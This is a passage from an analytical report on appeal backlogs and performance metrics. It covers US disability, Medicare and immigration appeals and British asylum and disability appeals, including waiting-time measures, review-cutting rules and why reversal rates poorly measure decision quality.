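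Clearing the earlier stages can still make sense. The combined number of pending initial claims, reconsiderations and hearings fell from 1.77 million to 1.54 million in fiscal 2025. A claimant who reaches a judge a year sooner may be better off even if the hearing queue is somewhat longer. Whether it rises or falls, the hearing backlog alone is a poor measure of how the whole system is doing.

### Waiting times measured on finished cases

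Social Security reports the average time that hearings took for cases its offices finished in a given period, so people who are still waiting do not count until their cases close. That average rose 4%, from 264 days in October 2025 to 275 days in July 2026, while the backlog grew by 30%.

A comparison with the time to clear over a longer period shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | July 2026 |
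|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog at the end of the period | 262,000 | 281,000 | 362,000 |
| Average processing time of finished cases | 342 days | 285 days | 275 days |
| Time to clear at that period's pace | 226 days | 260 days | 301 days |

The official average fell by 67 days, while the time to clear rose by 75. Both figures are correct. Many of the cases closed in fiscal 2024 had joined a longer queue in earlier years, so their average described conditions that were already improving. The time to clear estimates how long a new appellant will wait if the pace holds, but a single month can distort it. October 2025 was so slow that the time to clear was 206 working days, the same as in July, although the backlog was much smaller.

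If receipts and decisions stay level, as they nearly were in July, Little's law suggests the average processing time will rise gradually towards 300 days. Social Security's target for fiscal 2027 is 240 days.

The age of waiting cases gives an earlier warning than the average for finished ones, but it can mislead at first because a surge of new cases lowers the average age of the queue. In the hearing offices, this average fell from 154 days in October to 151 in March, while the backlog was growing fast. The share of cases that had waited more than 180 days stayed close to 30% until March, then rose as the new cases aged. It reached 38% in July, or 136,000 people, up from 88,000. The number waiting more than a year fell slightly over the same months, so the offices evidently did not neglect their oldest cases.

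That choice also affects the official average processing time. An office that finishes many old cases makes its average worse, because each long wait enters the figures only when the case closes. An office could improve its average by deciding recent, easy cases and leaving difficult ones undecided, and a manager judged on that average has a reason to do this.

The Social Security Administration (2026) announced that hearing waits had fallen by 40% to "historic lows", while the hearing backlog was close to its peak for the year. A 40% fall to about 265 days implies an earlier wait of about 440 days, well above the fiscal 2024 average of 342. In its *SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (2026), the agency instead gave the reduction as nearly 80 days, which fits the fiscal 2024 average.

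Whether the backlog of initial claims has grown or shrunk also depends on the starting date. In October 2026 Social Security reported a 23% fall since fiscal 2024, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). But the backlog had been growing again for months. It rose about 10%, from about 830,000 in a March 2026 agency announcement to 911,000 at the end of September, the figure reported in IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026).

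Romig and O'Connor found a more extreme case of selective counting in Social Security's telephone service. The "average speed of answer" covers only callers who reach an agent. In 2025 it left out 25 million callers who hung up, lost the connection or got a busy signal. Most people who want an agent choose a callback, which typically takes over an hour, but the agency records their wait as zero minutes. Appeal figures can mislead in the same way if they leave out people who withdraw, die or give up before a decision.

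### How the disability backlog fell

The 2026 backlog is small by the standards of the previous decade. About 1.1 million people were waiting for a disability hearing at the start of 2017. According to Moneywise, hiring between 2016 and 2018 helped bring the number below one million, and it had fallen to 261,574 by September 2024. Romig and O'Connor also credit dedicated funding and close oversight by Congress for the decline.

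Hiring was only part of the reason Social Security's hearing backlog shrank. In fiscal 2016 claimants filed about 698,000 hearing requests and judges completed 652,000 cases, so the backlog was still growing. In fiscal 2019 there were about 510,000 requests and 794,000 completed cases, and the backlog fell by more than 280,000. Annual filings had fallen by nearly 190,000 over the three years, and annual completions had risen by some 140,000. By this measure, fewer filings accounted for more than half of the shift from a growing backlog to a shrinking one, and extra capacity for the rest. The agency needed both to clear the backlog as quickly as it did.

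After 2019 the hearing offices completed fewer cases, but the backlog kept falling. In fiscal 2024 they completed 423,000 cases, just over half the 2019 total, while claimants filed only 363,000 requests. Fewer people had applied for benefits during the pandemic, when Social Security's local offices were closed to most visitors. The agency had also restored the reconsideration stage in ten states where claimants had gone straight from a first refusal to a judge. And a growing number of claims were held up at the state agencies.

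Some of the success therefore came from work that had only been postponed. It also left the hearing offices with a smaller staff, sized for unusually few requests. By early 2026 Social Security had fewer administrative law judges than at any time in at least 20 years. An agency that cuts capacity as soon as a backlog shrinks saves money while filings stay low, but has little spare capacity when they rise again.

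Claimants still faced long waits after the backlog began to fall. The average wait was 633 days in September 2017, months into the decline, and still 594 days the following June, because the cases judges were closing had spent most of their time in the old, longer queue.

### The Medicare hospital backlog

Medicare's backlog of hospital appeals grew faster than the disability backlog and ended differently. It began when private contractors, known as recovery auditors, started reviewing hospital claims that Medicare had already paid and keeping a percentage of the money they recovered. They often decided that a hospital should have treated a patient as an outpatient, which costs Medicare less than a short admission. The auditors earned more by rejecting more claims, while the health department paid for the hearings if hospitals appealed.

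Hospitals appealed in large numbers, and requests for a hearing before a Medicare administrative law judge rose from about 59,600 in fiscal 2011 to more than 384,000 in fiscal 2013. The law required a decision within 90 days. In 2013 the department stopped assigning most new appeals from hospitals and other providers to judges, because the judges already had more than they could handle. The backlog passed 800,000, and the judges could decide about 72,000 cases a year. At that rate, clearing it would take about 11 years, even with no new appeals.

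The American Hospital Association sued the department in 2014 for missing the 90-day deadline. In December 2016 a federal judge ordered the department to reduce the backlog in annual steps and eliminate it by the end of 2020, but the order didn't provide any more judges to hear appeals. The department objected that it could meet the schedule only by paying many claims whether or not they were valid. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2017, holding that the judge first had to determine whether the department could comply lawfully.

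In 2018, Congress raised the hearing office's annual budget from about $107 million to $182 million. The department could then forecast when it would clear the backlog, and in November the judge issued a new order that largely followed its projections. The department had to clear 19% of the 426,594 pending appeals by the end of fiscal 2019, 49% by the end of 2020, 75% by the end of 2021 and the rest by the end of 2022. It had cleared nearly all of them by the final deadline.

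The backlog had peaked at roughly 880,000 appeals in 2015, so about half of it was gone before the new money could have had much effect. Settlements removed many of these appeals. In 2014 the department offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount for short admissions if they dropped their appeals, and more than 1,900 hospitals accepted, giving up about 300,000 claims. Some of those claims were still at earlier stages of appeal, so the settlements cut the hearing backlog by less than 300,000. Filings also dropped sharply after the department restricted the auditors' reviews of short admissions. The new judges worked mostly on the remaining half, when far fewer appeals were arriving than at the peak.

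Settlements cleared cases quickly because hospitals had many similar claims, and both sides could treat them as a sum of money. The hospitals received 68% whether or not an admission was justified, so the department paid some bad claims and underpaid some good ones. Disability appeals can't be settled this way because under Social Security's rules a claimant is either disabled or not. Someone who can't work also needs the full monthly benefit, and often the health insurance that comes with it.

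## Clearing a backlog by speeding up or cutting review

An agency that can't settle its appeals or hire enough reviewers can still spend less time on each case, or stop hearing most of them. The US Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions on whether to deport people, has tried both. The Board and the judges belong to the Executive Office for Immigration Review, part of the Justice Department. Immigrants and the government can both appeal to the Board, but only immigrants can challenge a loss there in a federal court of appeals.

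### Affirmance without opinion

The Board received fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. In 1999 the department cut back the use of three-member panels and let a single member uphold some decisions without writing reasons, a procedure called affirmance without opinion. In 2002 it made this procedure compulsory whenever the judge's result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues were either clearly settled by precedent or too slight to need a written opinion. The same reform cut the Board's authorised membership from 23 to 11.

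The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) credits the first round with a 50% gain in productivity in fiscal 2001. The department reported that the Board's backlog fell from about 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 33,000 in October 2004.

Many of the disputes then moved to the federal courts. Immigrants filed fewer than 2,000 petitions against Board decisions in fiscal 2001 and more than 12,000 in fiscal 2005. Some increase was bound to follow when the Board decided more appeals, but its output had grown far less than sixfold. Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005), in *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions in Federal Court?*, found that the share of Board decisions challenged in court had risen from about 5% to about 25%. An immigrant who gets an order without reasons can't tell whether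 anyone considered their argument, which makes a further appeal more tempting.

Some federal judges harshly criticized the decisions that reached them. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that immigration adjudication had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice". Over the previous year, his court had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 petitions it decided on the merits, compared with 18% of other civil cases that the government was defending. Posner did not claim to know whether a shortage of resources was to blame. The courts still upheld the practice of affirmance without opinion, holding that immigrants have no right to a particular form of Board decision. They reviewed the immigration judge's reasoning instead, so federal judges had to do work that the Board had stopped doing.

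It is also unclear how much time the reforms saved the average appellant. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2012 that the Executive Office counted time from different points for different kinds of appeal. The office reported an average of 54 days for appeals before one member, but the whole process took 372 days.

### A bigger Board and a bigger backlog

The Board had 37,285 appeals pending in fiscal 2015 and 202,946 at the end of fiscal 2025, which implies that receipts exceeded decisions by an average of nearly 17,000 a year. The department had enlarged the Board in stages to 28 authorised members in 2024, yet annual output exceeded the 2015 level in only four of the ten years after 2015. In April 2025 the department cut the Board to 15 authorised members, arguing that the extra posts had not clearly produced extra decisions.

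The Executive Office supports this argument with figures from the first and last quarters of fiscal 2025:

| | October–December 2024 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 | 10 to 13, plus 6 temporary |
| Cases decided | 8,405 | 11,473 |
| Cases per member | 300 | about 600 to 720 |

The large increase suggests that the number of members was not the main limit on output in 2024, but it doesn't show that the decisions were as good as before. Staff attorneys do much of the preparation, and the quarterly totals don't separate easy cases from hard ones, so a change in the attorneys' work or in the mix of cases could have raised output per member.

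The department also argued that even with more resources and better management, the Board could not keep up with new appeals and reduce the backlog without major reform. In 2025 the Board was certainly deciding far fewer appeals than it received. More than sixty former immigration judges and Board members put new filings at roughly 400 per working day, or about 100,000 a year. At its pace in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the Board would decide about 46,000 a year. But the department's own figures weaken its claim about resources. If each member kept up that quarter's pace, a Board of 35 to 41 members could decide 100,000 appeals a year. That would be expensive and require many more support staff, but it is not vastly more than the 28 members authorised in 2024.

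### Dismissal by default

In February 2026 the department issued an interim rule that gave up on deciding most appeals. Until then the Board could dismiss an appeal without considering its merits only for listed reasons, such as lateness or a failure to say what was wrong with the decision. Under the new rule, dismissal would be the normal outcome:

1. The losing side files a notice of appeal within 10 days of the judge's decision, instead of 30, and lists every issue. It loses any issue it leaves out.
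2. A single Board member dismisses the appeal or refers it to the full Board.
3. If the member refers it, a majority of the permanent members must vote to hear it within 10 days of filing. If they don't vote in time, the appeal fails.
4. The Board issues its dismissal within 15 days of filing, and the immigration judge's decision becomes the final one.
5. An immigrant who has lost can petition a federal court of appeals within 30 days.

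Most people refused asylum would keep the 30-day deadline because a statute sets it. The shorter deadline would still apply to anyone the judge had ruled ineligible to apply for asylum, for example because they missed the one-year filing limit. The Board would continue to decide appeals about releasing detainees on bond, since those cannot go directly to a federal court.

Five legal aid and refugee organisations sued, and on March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the 10-day deadline, the loss of unlisted issues and the default dismissal (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, 2026). He treated the three provisions as one mechanism because each made the others harsher. An immigrant would have had 10 days to write a notice that could persuade first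 one member and then a majority, before there was a transcript of the hearing.

US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. The department had relied on an exception for internal procedure, but Moss held that it did not cover a change under which an immigrant "will almost certainly lose his case before the BIA before it even begins". The ruling left other parts of the rule in force. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) lists a single 20-day deadline for both sides' written arguments, almost no extensions, and limits of 90 or 180 days for the Board to decide once the file is complete.

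The court objected to the missing consultation, and the department has since held one. It received 1,615 comments and published a final rule on November 17, 2026 (Valdez, 2026, *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*). The rule brings back all three cancelled parts for decisions issued on or after December 17. Moss did not decide whether the scheme is consistent with the immigration statute or whether the department had adequately justified it, so opponents can still raise both questions.

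The deadline has also become stricter since the final rule appeared. Under an earlier precedent, the Board could excuse a late appeal in extraordinary circumstances. On November 23 it overruled that precedent and held that it has no power to relax the deadline (Lerner, 2026, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*). The department had invoked this exception only six days earlier (Navarro, 2026, *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*).

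### The case for cutting review

The department's main argument is that an appeal postpones deportation, sometimes for years, so it can be worth filing even if it is bound to fail. The Executive Office argues that the Board has largely become a means of delay, and that its members should spend their time on the 200,000 existing appeals and on new cases that raise new legal questions. It adds that the Board rarely sustains an appeal on the merits, though this doesn't count the cases the Board remands. An immigrant with a good case would at least reach a federal court within weeks.

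The rule would probably shrink the backlog. It does not apply to pending appeals, but it would stop nearly all new ones from joining them. At its late fiscal 2025 pace, the Board would need about four and a half years to decide the 202,946 pending appeals. Without the rule, and with filings near 100,000 a year, the backlog would keep growing. Jacobs (2026) supports the rule on these grounds on behalf of the Center for Immigration Studies in *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts’ Appellate Efficiency Rule*, and suggests further measures to speed up the system.

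The short deadline is harder to justify. The department argues that nobody needs 30 days because electronic filing has removed postal delays, and that immigrants have already had time to find a lawyer for the hearing and can file the notice themselves. But postal delay is only a small part of the problem. Just 33% of people in deportation proceedings in 2024 had a lawyer. The rest would have to work out what the judge got wrong and explain it in writing, often in a foreign language and sometimes from a detention centre. They would also have to pay the fee, which *Nueva regla migratoria reduce a 10 días el plazo para apelar decisiones* (Cardozo, 2026) says is now $1,060, or ask for a waiver. The Amica Center, one of the organisations that sued, told the court that it would often hear about a case only after the deadline had passed.

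Raising the appeal fee to about $900 seems to have deterred few people. The Executive Office observed early in 2026 that the number of appeals had not noticeably fallen, perhaps because waivers remained available. The observation was preliminary, but it suggests that higher fees may not do much to control filings.

### What happens to the dismissed appeals

Officials and critics disagree about how much attention a dismissed appeal would get. The Executive Office states that the Board will consider the entire record before dismissing a case. But the interim rule requires the single member to dismiss "without further consideration" unless they refer the appeal to colleagues, and at that point the record contains no transcript. According to the former judges and Board members, within 10 days a clerk would have to register the appeal and check the fee, a staff attorney would have to read the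 file and recommend an outcome, a member would have to decide whether to refer it, and, if the member refers it, the full Board would have to deliberate and vote. Weekends and holidays often leave only five or six working days for this, too few to give most appeals a serious reading. If members referred even one appeal in twenty, each permanent member would have to vote on about 20 cases every working day, on top of the old backlog.

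Some of them would have succeeded. Brooklyn Defender Services, another of the organisations that sued, told the court that the Board had decided 45 of the appeals the organisation had filed since 2021, and had reversed or remanded 23 of them. Its lawyers presumably choose strong cases and argue them well, so other appellants would do worse. But the figure shows that the Board was still correcting immigration judges' mistakes.

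An immigrant whose appeal the Board dismisses can petition a federal court, but the court's review does not fully replace the Board's. In many cases the court can review questions of law but not the judge's discretionary decisions, and filing a petition does not automatically stop the deportation. The immigrant may also have lost the chance to raise arguments left out of the notice of appeal. Moss expected years of litigation about which arguments people had given up, and thought it very possible that some valid claims "will be lost forever".

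The department does not expect a significant rise in petitions. It reasons that people who would have lost before the Board will go to court as before, and that people who would have won could not have gone to court anyway. The second point is wrong, because someone whose appeal the Board would have allowed now receives a dismissal, and so has both a reason and a right to petition. The department concedes that issuing more decisions each year may produce more petitions each year, and accepts this in exchange for faster decisions.

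The two petition rates that Palmer and colleagues found give a rough idea of how many cases would reach the courts. If the Board dismissed 100,000 appeals a year and 5% of the losers petitioned, the courts would receive 5,000 cases. At 25%, they would receive 25,000. The federal courts of appeals now take about 40,000 appeals of every kind a year. The true number would depend on how many people can find a lawyer and avoid deportation in the meantime, but the experience after 2002 suggests that the petition rate may rise when people stop getting an explanation.

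The Board's backlog will probably fall either way, and the department will be able to report that as a success. A fair account would also count the extra petitions, the cases that courts send back, and the people deported without a reviewer having read their file, who don't appear in any queue.

### Faster asylum decisions in Britain

Britain sped up first decisions on asylum claims, the stage before appeal, and the backlog reappeared at the tribunal. In December 2022 the government promised to clear about 92,000 older claims within a year. The Home Office hired many more caseworkers and replaced interviews with questionnaires for some nationalities whose claims nearly always succeed. By its own figures, it closed 112,138 cases in 2023. It granted 51,469, refused 25,550, and closed the other 35,119 without deciding whether the person needed protection, mostly because it treated the claim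 as withdrawn.

The queue for first asylum decisions shrank from about 175,000 people in June 2023 to about 91,000 two years later, but the number of appeals waiting at the First-tier Tribunal, the court that hears them, rose from about 7,000 at the start of 2023 to about 51,000 in March 2025. Faster decisions were only part of the reason. The share of claims granted also fell, from 67% in 2023 to 47% in 2024, because officials had dealt with many of the strongest claims first and a stricter legal test applied to newer ones. As a result, a much larger share of decisions gave people a reason to appeal. The quality of decisions may have fallen too. In the Home Office's sample checks, 52% of asylum decisions met its own standard in 2023–24, down from 72% the year before.

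People who appeal usually stay in government accommodation until the tribunal decides, so the state saved less money than the fall in the first queue suggests. In August 2025, when appeals took about a year on average, the government announced a new independent body where trained adjudicators would hear asylum appeals instead of tribunal judges. Its November 2025 policy paper, *Restoring Order and Control*, kept the plan and added that people should normally have one appeal covering all their grounds. The government was also legislating for a 24-week time limit on appeals by people in asylum accommodation.

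Unlike the American rule, the British plan provides for more adjudicators to hear the appeals that follow faster refusals. Its time limit creates no capacity by itself, just as Medicare's 90-day limit created none. Whether the plan helps depends on recruitment and on how well the new adjudicators decide. If they work fast but leave obvious legal errors uncorrected, people who lose would take their cases to the higher courts, as happened with the Board's decisions after 2002.

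### Quotas for immigration judges

An agency can also keep the procedure unchanged and tell reviewers to work faster. From October 2018 the Executive Office required immigration judges to complete 700 cases a year, about three every working day, to earn a satisfactory rating. To protect quality, it also required judges to keep the share of their appealed decisions sent back by higher bodies below 15%. A dashboard on each judge's computer showed progress towards the targets in green, yellow or red.

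Judges completed about 277,000 cases in fiscal 2019, up from about 195,000 the year before, although the office had also hired more judges. The courts' backlog still passed one million in 2019 because new cases arrived even faster. The judges' union objected that judges whose jobs depend on how many cases they complete have a personal interest in refusing adjournments, even when an immigrant needs more time to find a lawyer or obtain documents. The office suspended the quotas in 2021.

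A limit on remands is better than no quality check, but it detects only the errors that somebody appeals and a reviewer notices, so it relies on the appeal body examining cases properly. Under the Board's new rule, an immigration judge's remand rate would fall close to zero no matter how carelessly the judge worked.

### The judge who approved nearly everyone

Rushing disability decisions can produce wrongful approvals as easily as wrongful refusals. In 2007, Social Security asked its administrative law judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. A refusal takes longer to write than an approval, because the judge must explain what is wrong with the claimant's evidence in enough detail to survive an appeal. There is also no government lawyer to contest an approval. The judges' union sued, arguing that the target therefore pushed its members towards approving claims. A federal appeals court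 dismissed the suit in 2015, holding that the dispute was about working conditions and belonged in another forum, without deciding whether the target had that effect.

David Daugherty, a judge in the Huntington, West Virginia, hearing office, was the most extreme example. In fiscal 2010 he decided 1,284 cases and approved all but four. That is about five decisions per working day, two and a half times the average for available judges in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal exposed his record in 2011, and a Senate committee published an investigation two years later. Other judges also approved more than nine in ten of their cases. Someone should have checked their decisions, although a high approval rate doesn't prove error.

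Daugherty was also corrupt. He assigned himself the cases of Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer who advertised heavily for disability clients, and told Conn each month what medical evidence he needed to approve them. Conn got it from doctors who would sign forms that Conn had largely filled in. Daugherty often skipped the hearing. He admitted taking more than $609,000 from Conn over about six years, during which he decided about 3,100 of Conn's cases. He went to prison in 2017. The government estimated the lifetime cost of the benefits at more than $550 million.

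A production target helps explain why the bribery scheme lasted, though it did not cause it. Two employees in Huntington, Sarah Carver and Jennifer Griffith, reported Daugherty's conduct for years, but their managers had little reason to listen because his output helped the office meet its monthly goals. Daugherty also approved almost every claim, so there were almost no appeals that could have exposed him, and he looked efficient on every measure his superiors followed. Social Security has since limited how many cases a judge can receive in a year.

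The effort to correct the approvals hurt people who may have known nothing about the bribes. In 2015 the agency told about 1,500 of Conn's former clients that it would decide their cases again without the suspect doctors' evidence. They had to prove that they had been disabled when Daugherty approved them, sometimes eight or nine years earlier, and many could no longer obtain their medical records. Hundreds lost their benefits. In *Hicks v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had violated due process by refusing to let the claimants argue that the evidence in their own cases was genuine.

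## What a reversal rate does and does not measure

A reversal rate is not the error rate of the original decisions. An appeal body sees only the decisions that someone has challenged, often with new evidence or under a different legal test, and it makes mistakes of its own. People on opposite sides of arguments about appeals still tend to quote reversal rates as a measure of the original decisions' quality. The US Justice Department defended its plan to dismiss most immigration appeals by saying that the Board rarely sustains one on the merits. Critics of British disability benefits can point out that tribunals overturn nearly two-thirds of the decisions they hear.

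### Two agencies with almost the same reversal rate

The invented system described earlier refuses 1.2 million people a year, 120,000 of them wrongly. Suppose reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. A second invented agency is more careful. It also refuses 1.2 million people but gets only 2% of those refusals wrong. Its letters explain the reasons clearly, so 90% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, compared with only 5% of those it rightly refuses.

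| | Careless agency | Careful agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 120,000 (10%) | 24,000 (2%) |
| Appeals by the wrongly refused | 30,000 | 21,600 |
| Appeals by the rightly refused | 86,400 | 58,800 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 27,000 | 19,440 |
| Right refusals reversed | 4,320 | 2,940 |
| Reversal rate | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 93,000 | 4,560 |

The careful agency makes a fifth as many mistakes as the careless one and leaves about a twentieth as many uncorrected, but it looks slightly worse if only reversal rates are compared. Reviewers upheld only 3,000 of the 93,000 wrong refusals that stand at the careless agency, and never saw the rest.

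Knowing exactly how accurate the reviewers are would help only a little. It would allow an analyst to work out how many of the appealed refusals were wrong:

share of appealed refusals that were wrong = (reversal rate − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%)

For the careless agency this gives 25.8%, or 30,000 of its 116,400 appeals. But nobody has examined the 1,083,600 refusals that people accepted. The share of the agency's refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all of those were right, to 92.8%, if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures alone can't rule out either. Medicare Advantage has the same gap, because patients never challenge most denials.

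The reversal rate can also change while the quality of decisions stays the same. Suppose the careless agency introduces a fee that halves the number of appeals from rightly refused people and deters nobody else. Its reversal rate rises from 26.9% to 39.8%, although its officials decide cases exactly as before.

### Reversals of decisions that were right at the time

Appellants often bring evidence that the first official never had, such as a specialist's report or a convincing account of what they can't do. Whether a reversal based on such evidence shows that the agency made a mistake depends on why the evidence was missing. Refusing a claim was probably correct if the claimant had ignored two requests for medical records, but it was a mistake if the official never asked for them, even if the refusal fit everything in the file.

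A claimant's health can also change between the decision and the appeal. A US disability claimant may wait more than a year between the first refusal and the hearing, and the judge can consider how the condition has developed since. If the claimant's back gets worse in the meantime, both the refusal and the later approval can be correct. British benefit tribunals, however, must decide the case on the claimant's circumstances at the date of the original decision, so a later decline in health should lead to a new claim instead of a successful appeal. Comparing the two countries' reversal rates would therefore be misleading even if their officials were equally good.

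Eric French and Jae Song found in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (2014) that more than 60% of the people whom US disability judges refused were receiving benefits within ten years, after further appeals or new applications. Some of the refusals were surely wrong, but many of these people had grown sicker, and the rules become easier to satisfy as a claimant gets older.

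The legal test also differs from one level to the next. A federal court reviewing a disability refusal decides whether the judge applied the law correctly and had enough evidence for the findings, not whether it would have approved the claim itself. The court may send a case back because the judge never explained why a doctor's opinion carried no weight, and the next decision may be another refusal with better reasons. The courts' 65% remand rate therefore partly measures how well judges explain their decisions. The courts also review only about 3% of the judges' decisions, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which nonetheless defends the courts' role. A test that favours the original decision lowers the reversal rate. The Board of Immigration Appeals must defer to immigration judges on questions of fact, so it will uphold some findings that its own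 members would not have made.

Reviewers' errors matter most when the original decisions are good. In the invented example, 4,320 of the careless agency's 31,320 reversals, or 14%, undo a correct refusal. If all the agency's original decisions were correct, its reviewers would still reverse 5% of the refusals they saw, all wrongly.

### Why contested cases are unusual

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, is the classic account of why some disputes go to trial and others don't. It covers civil lawsuits, where the two sides can settle. Each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and because a trial is expensive, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant.

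Suppose $10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $2,000. A plaintiff who expects a 70% chance of winning expects to net $5,000 from a trial. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 60%, the defendant expects to lose $8,000, including costs, so any settlement between $5,000 and $8,000 suits both sides. If the defendant puts it at 20%, the defendant expects to lose only $4,000, which is less than the plaintiff would accept, so they go to court.

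Disagreements that large are most likely in close cases. When the evidence clearly favours one side, both usually know it and settle. The cases left for trial are therefore mostly ones that either side could win. Priest and Klein concluded that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50%, whether most of the original claims were strong or weak.

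The 50% prediction depends on both sides having equal stakes and equally good information. Priest and Klein recognised that unequal stakes would change the result. Steven Shavell's *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) showed that if one side knows more than the other, the selected cases can produce any success rate. Appeals against agencies are even further from the original model. An agency usually can't offer someone half a disability pension to drop the case, and the appellant may pay nothing to appeal and have little idea of the chances. The 50% allowance rate at US disability hearings therefore does not confirm the theory.

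Contested cases are a selected group whatever the success rate. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that scholars have sometimes been too pessimistic about what can be inferred from such cases. Under the standard models, a change in the law that favours plaintiffs still tends to raise their success rate at trial, so a change in the rate can be informative even when its level is not. For an appeal system, this works only if the mix of people appealing stays roughly the same, and that mix changed when the careless agency introduced its fee.

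### The Board's 123 sustained appeals

The Executive Office for Immigration Review stated in a footnote to its February 2026 rule that the Board had sustained 123 of 55,065 case appeals (0.2%) on the merits between October 1, 2023, and September 15, 2025. The office concluded that the Board generally agrees with the decision under appeal, whichever side appeals.

The denominator leaves out appeals about bond, interim rulings and motions to reopen. The Board completed 80,147 appeals of all kinds in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), so these exclusions and the last two weeks of September 2025 together account for about 25,000 appeals. Excluding these types of appeal is reasonable for a figure about deportation decisions.

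The numerator is a bigger problem because it excludes remands. According to the footnote, the Board remands cases "for many reasons". Its two examples, updating a background check and letting an immigrant apply for a new form of relief, are harmless. The footnote doesn't give the number of remands or how many followed a mistake by the immigration judge.

Fourteen former appellate immigration judges (2026), who served on the Board between 2015 and 2025, called the statistic misleading in a public comment opposing the rule. They believe it counts only cases closed under the code "SUS", for sustained. The Board often sustains an appeal and sends the case back in the same decision, and staff may then enter it as "REM", for remand. In *Matter of H-C-R-C-*, a published 2024 decision, the Board ruled that the rape of a man in prison could amount to torture, found that the immigration judge had shown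 bias against him, and sustained the appeal. Because the Board also remanded the case to a new judge, a search for "SUS" might miss it.

Remands are common after a successful appeal because the Board can hardly ever find facts itself. The former judges give the example of an immigrant who fears persecution but is denied asylum for missing the one-year filing deadline. If the Board decides that the application was on time, it usually still can't grant asylum, because asylum also involves a discretionary judgment that the immigration judge has to make first. The Board therefore records a remand, even though the immigrant won the appeal. For part of the period, even when the Board decided that an immigrant qualified for protection, it sent the case back for security checks under a separate remand code.

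The former judges searched the Board's public reading room, applied the same exclusions as the department, and found more than 450 sustained appeals from October 2023 to December 2024. That is over three and a half times the official count, which covered a period about nine months longer. They also believe that thousands of cases, perhaps tens of thousands, were remanded because of an error, but neither they nor the department has published a total. The total matters because the appealing side would have won 3.9% of the 55,065 cases with 2,000 such remands and 18.4% with 10,000.

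These critics were defending an institution they had worked for, and their larger estimate rests on memory. The reading-room count is stronger evidence, since anyone can check the decisions. But counting every remand as a mistake would exaggerate in the other direction. The Board also ends some cases because the immigrant received a visa during the appeal, and those outcomes don't show whether the judge had been right to order deportation. The department could settle much of the dispute by sorting a few hundred randomly chosen remands by cause.

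### British disability appeals

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in Britain with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability, and 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it in April 2026. Claimants won 64% of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing in October to December 2025, the latest quarter with a separate PIP figure, according to Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*. That was three percentage points lower than a year earlier. The success rate for all benefit appeals was 58% in that quarter and 60% in April to June 2026, the period covered by the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

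The government's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) statistics show that tribunals overturned only 3% of initial PIP decisions at a hearing. This is compatible with the 64% figure, which is a share of hearings. The 3% is a share of all initial decisions, including generous awards that nobody had a reason to challenge and refusals that people accepted without appealing. Neither figure measures the share of PIP decisions that are wrong, which could be well above 3% or well below 64%.

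Both percentages also leave out "lapsed" appeals, which end before a hearing because the department changes its decision in the claimant's favour. These made up 20% of appeals against initial decisions and 47% of appeals against award reviews, in which the department reassesses someone who already receives PIP. If 100 people appealed against award reviews, the department would change its decision for 47. If the tribunal heard the other 53 and allowed 64%, another 34 would win, bringing the total to 81. The real number is probably lower because some appellants withdraw, and the 64% covers all PIP appeals, not only those against award reviews. Still, a success rate based only on hearings leaves out many of the decisions that appeals improve.

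Lapsing also changes which cases the tribunal sees. If the department concedes its weakest decisions early, a larger share of the cases that reach the tribunal are ones it can defend, and the success rate at hearings falls. In late 2025 the department seems to have conceded less, since the share of completed benefit appeals that went to a hearing rose from 60% to 66% in a year. If so, more strong appeals should have reached the tribunal and raised the success rate, but it fell by two percentage points. Claimants may have been bringing weaker cases, or tribunals may have become stricter, but the totals aren't detailed enough to tell which.

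The recorded reasons for overturning decisions are of limited help because the categories are too broad. When the Department for Work and Pensions began collecting reasons in 2012, before PIP existed, judges chose from a short list. They most often chose "cogent oral evidence", meaning that the claimant gave a convincing account in person. The department has since used similar categories for PIP. Officials can treat oral evidence as new and conclude that the original decision was reasonable. But PIP depends on everyday abilities such as cooking, washing and walking, and an assessor has normally already asked the claimant about them. If the tribunal learned something important by asking better questions, the assessment was poor. Another category covers cases in which the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. New evidence does not explain these reversals,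 but the category does not show whether the official or the tribunal judged the facts correctly.

### How much depends on the judge

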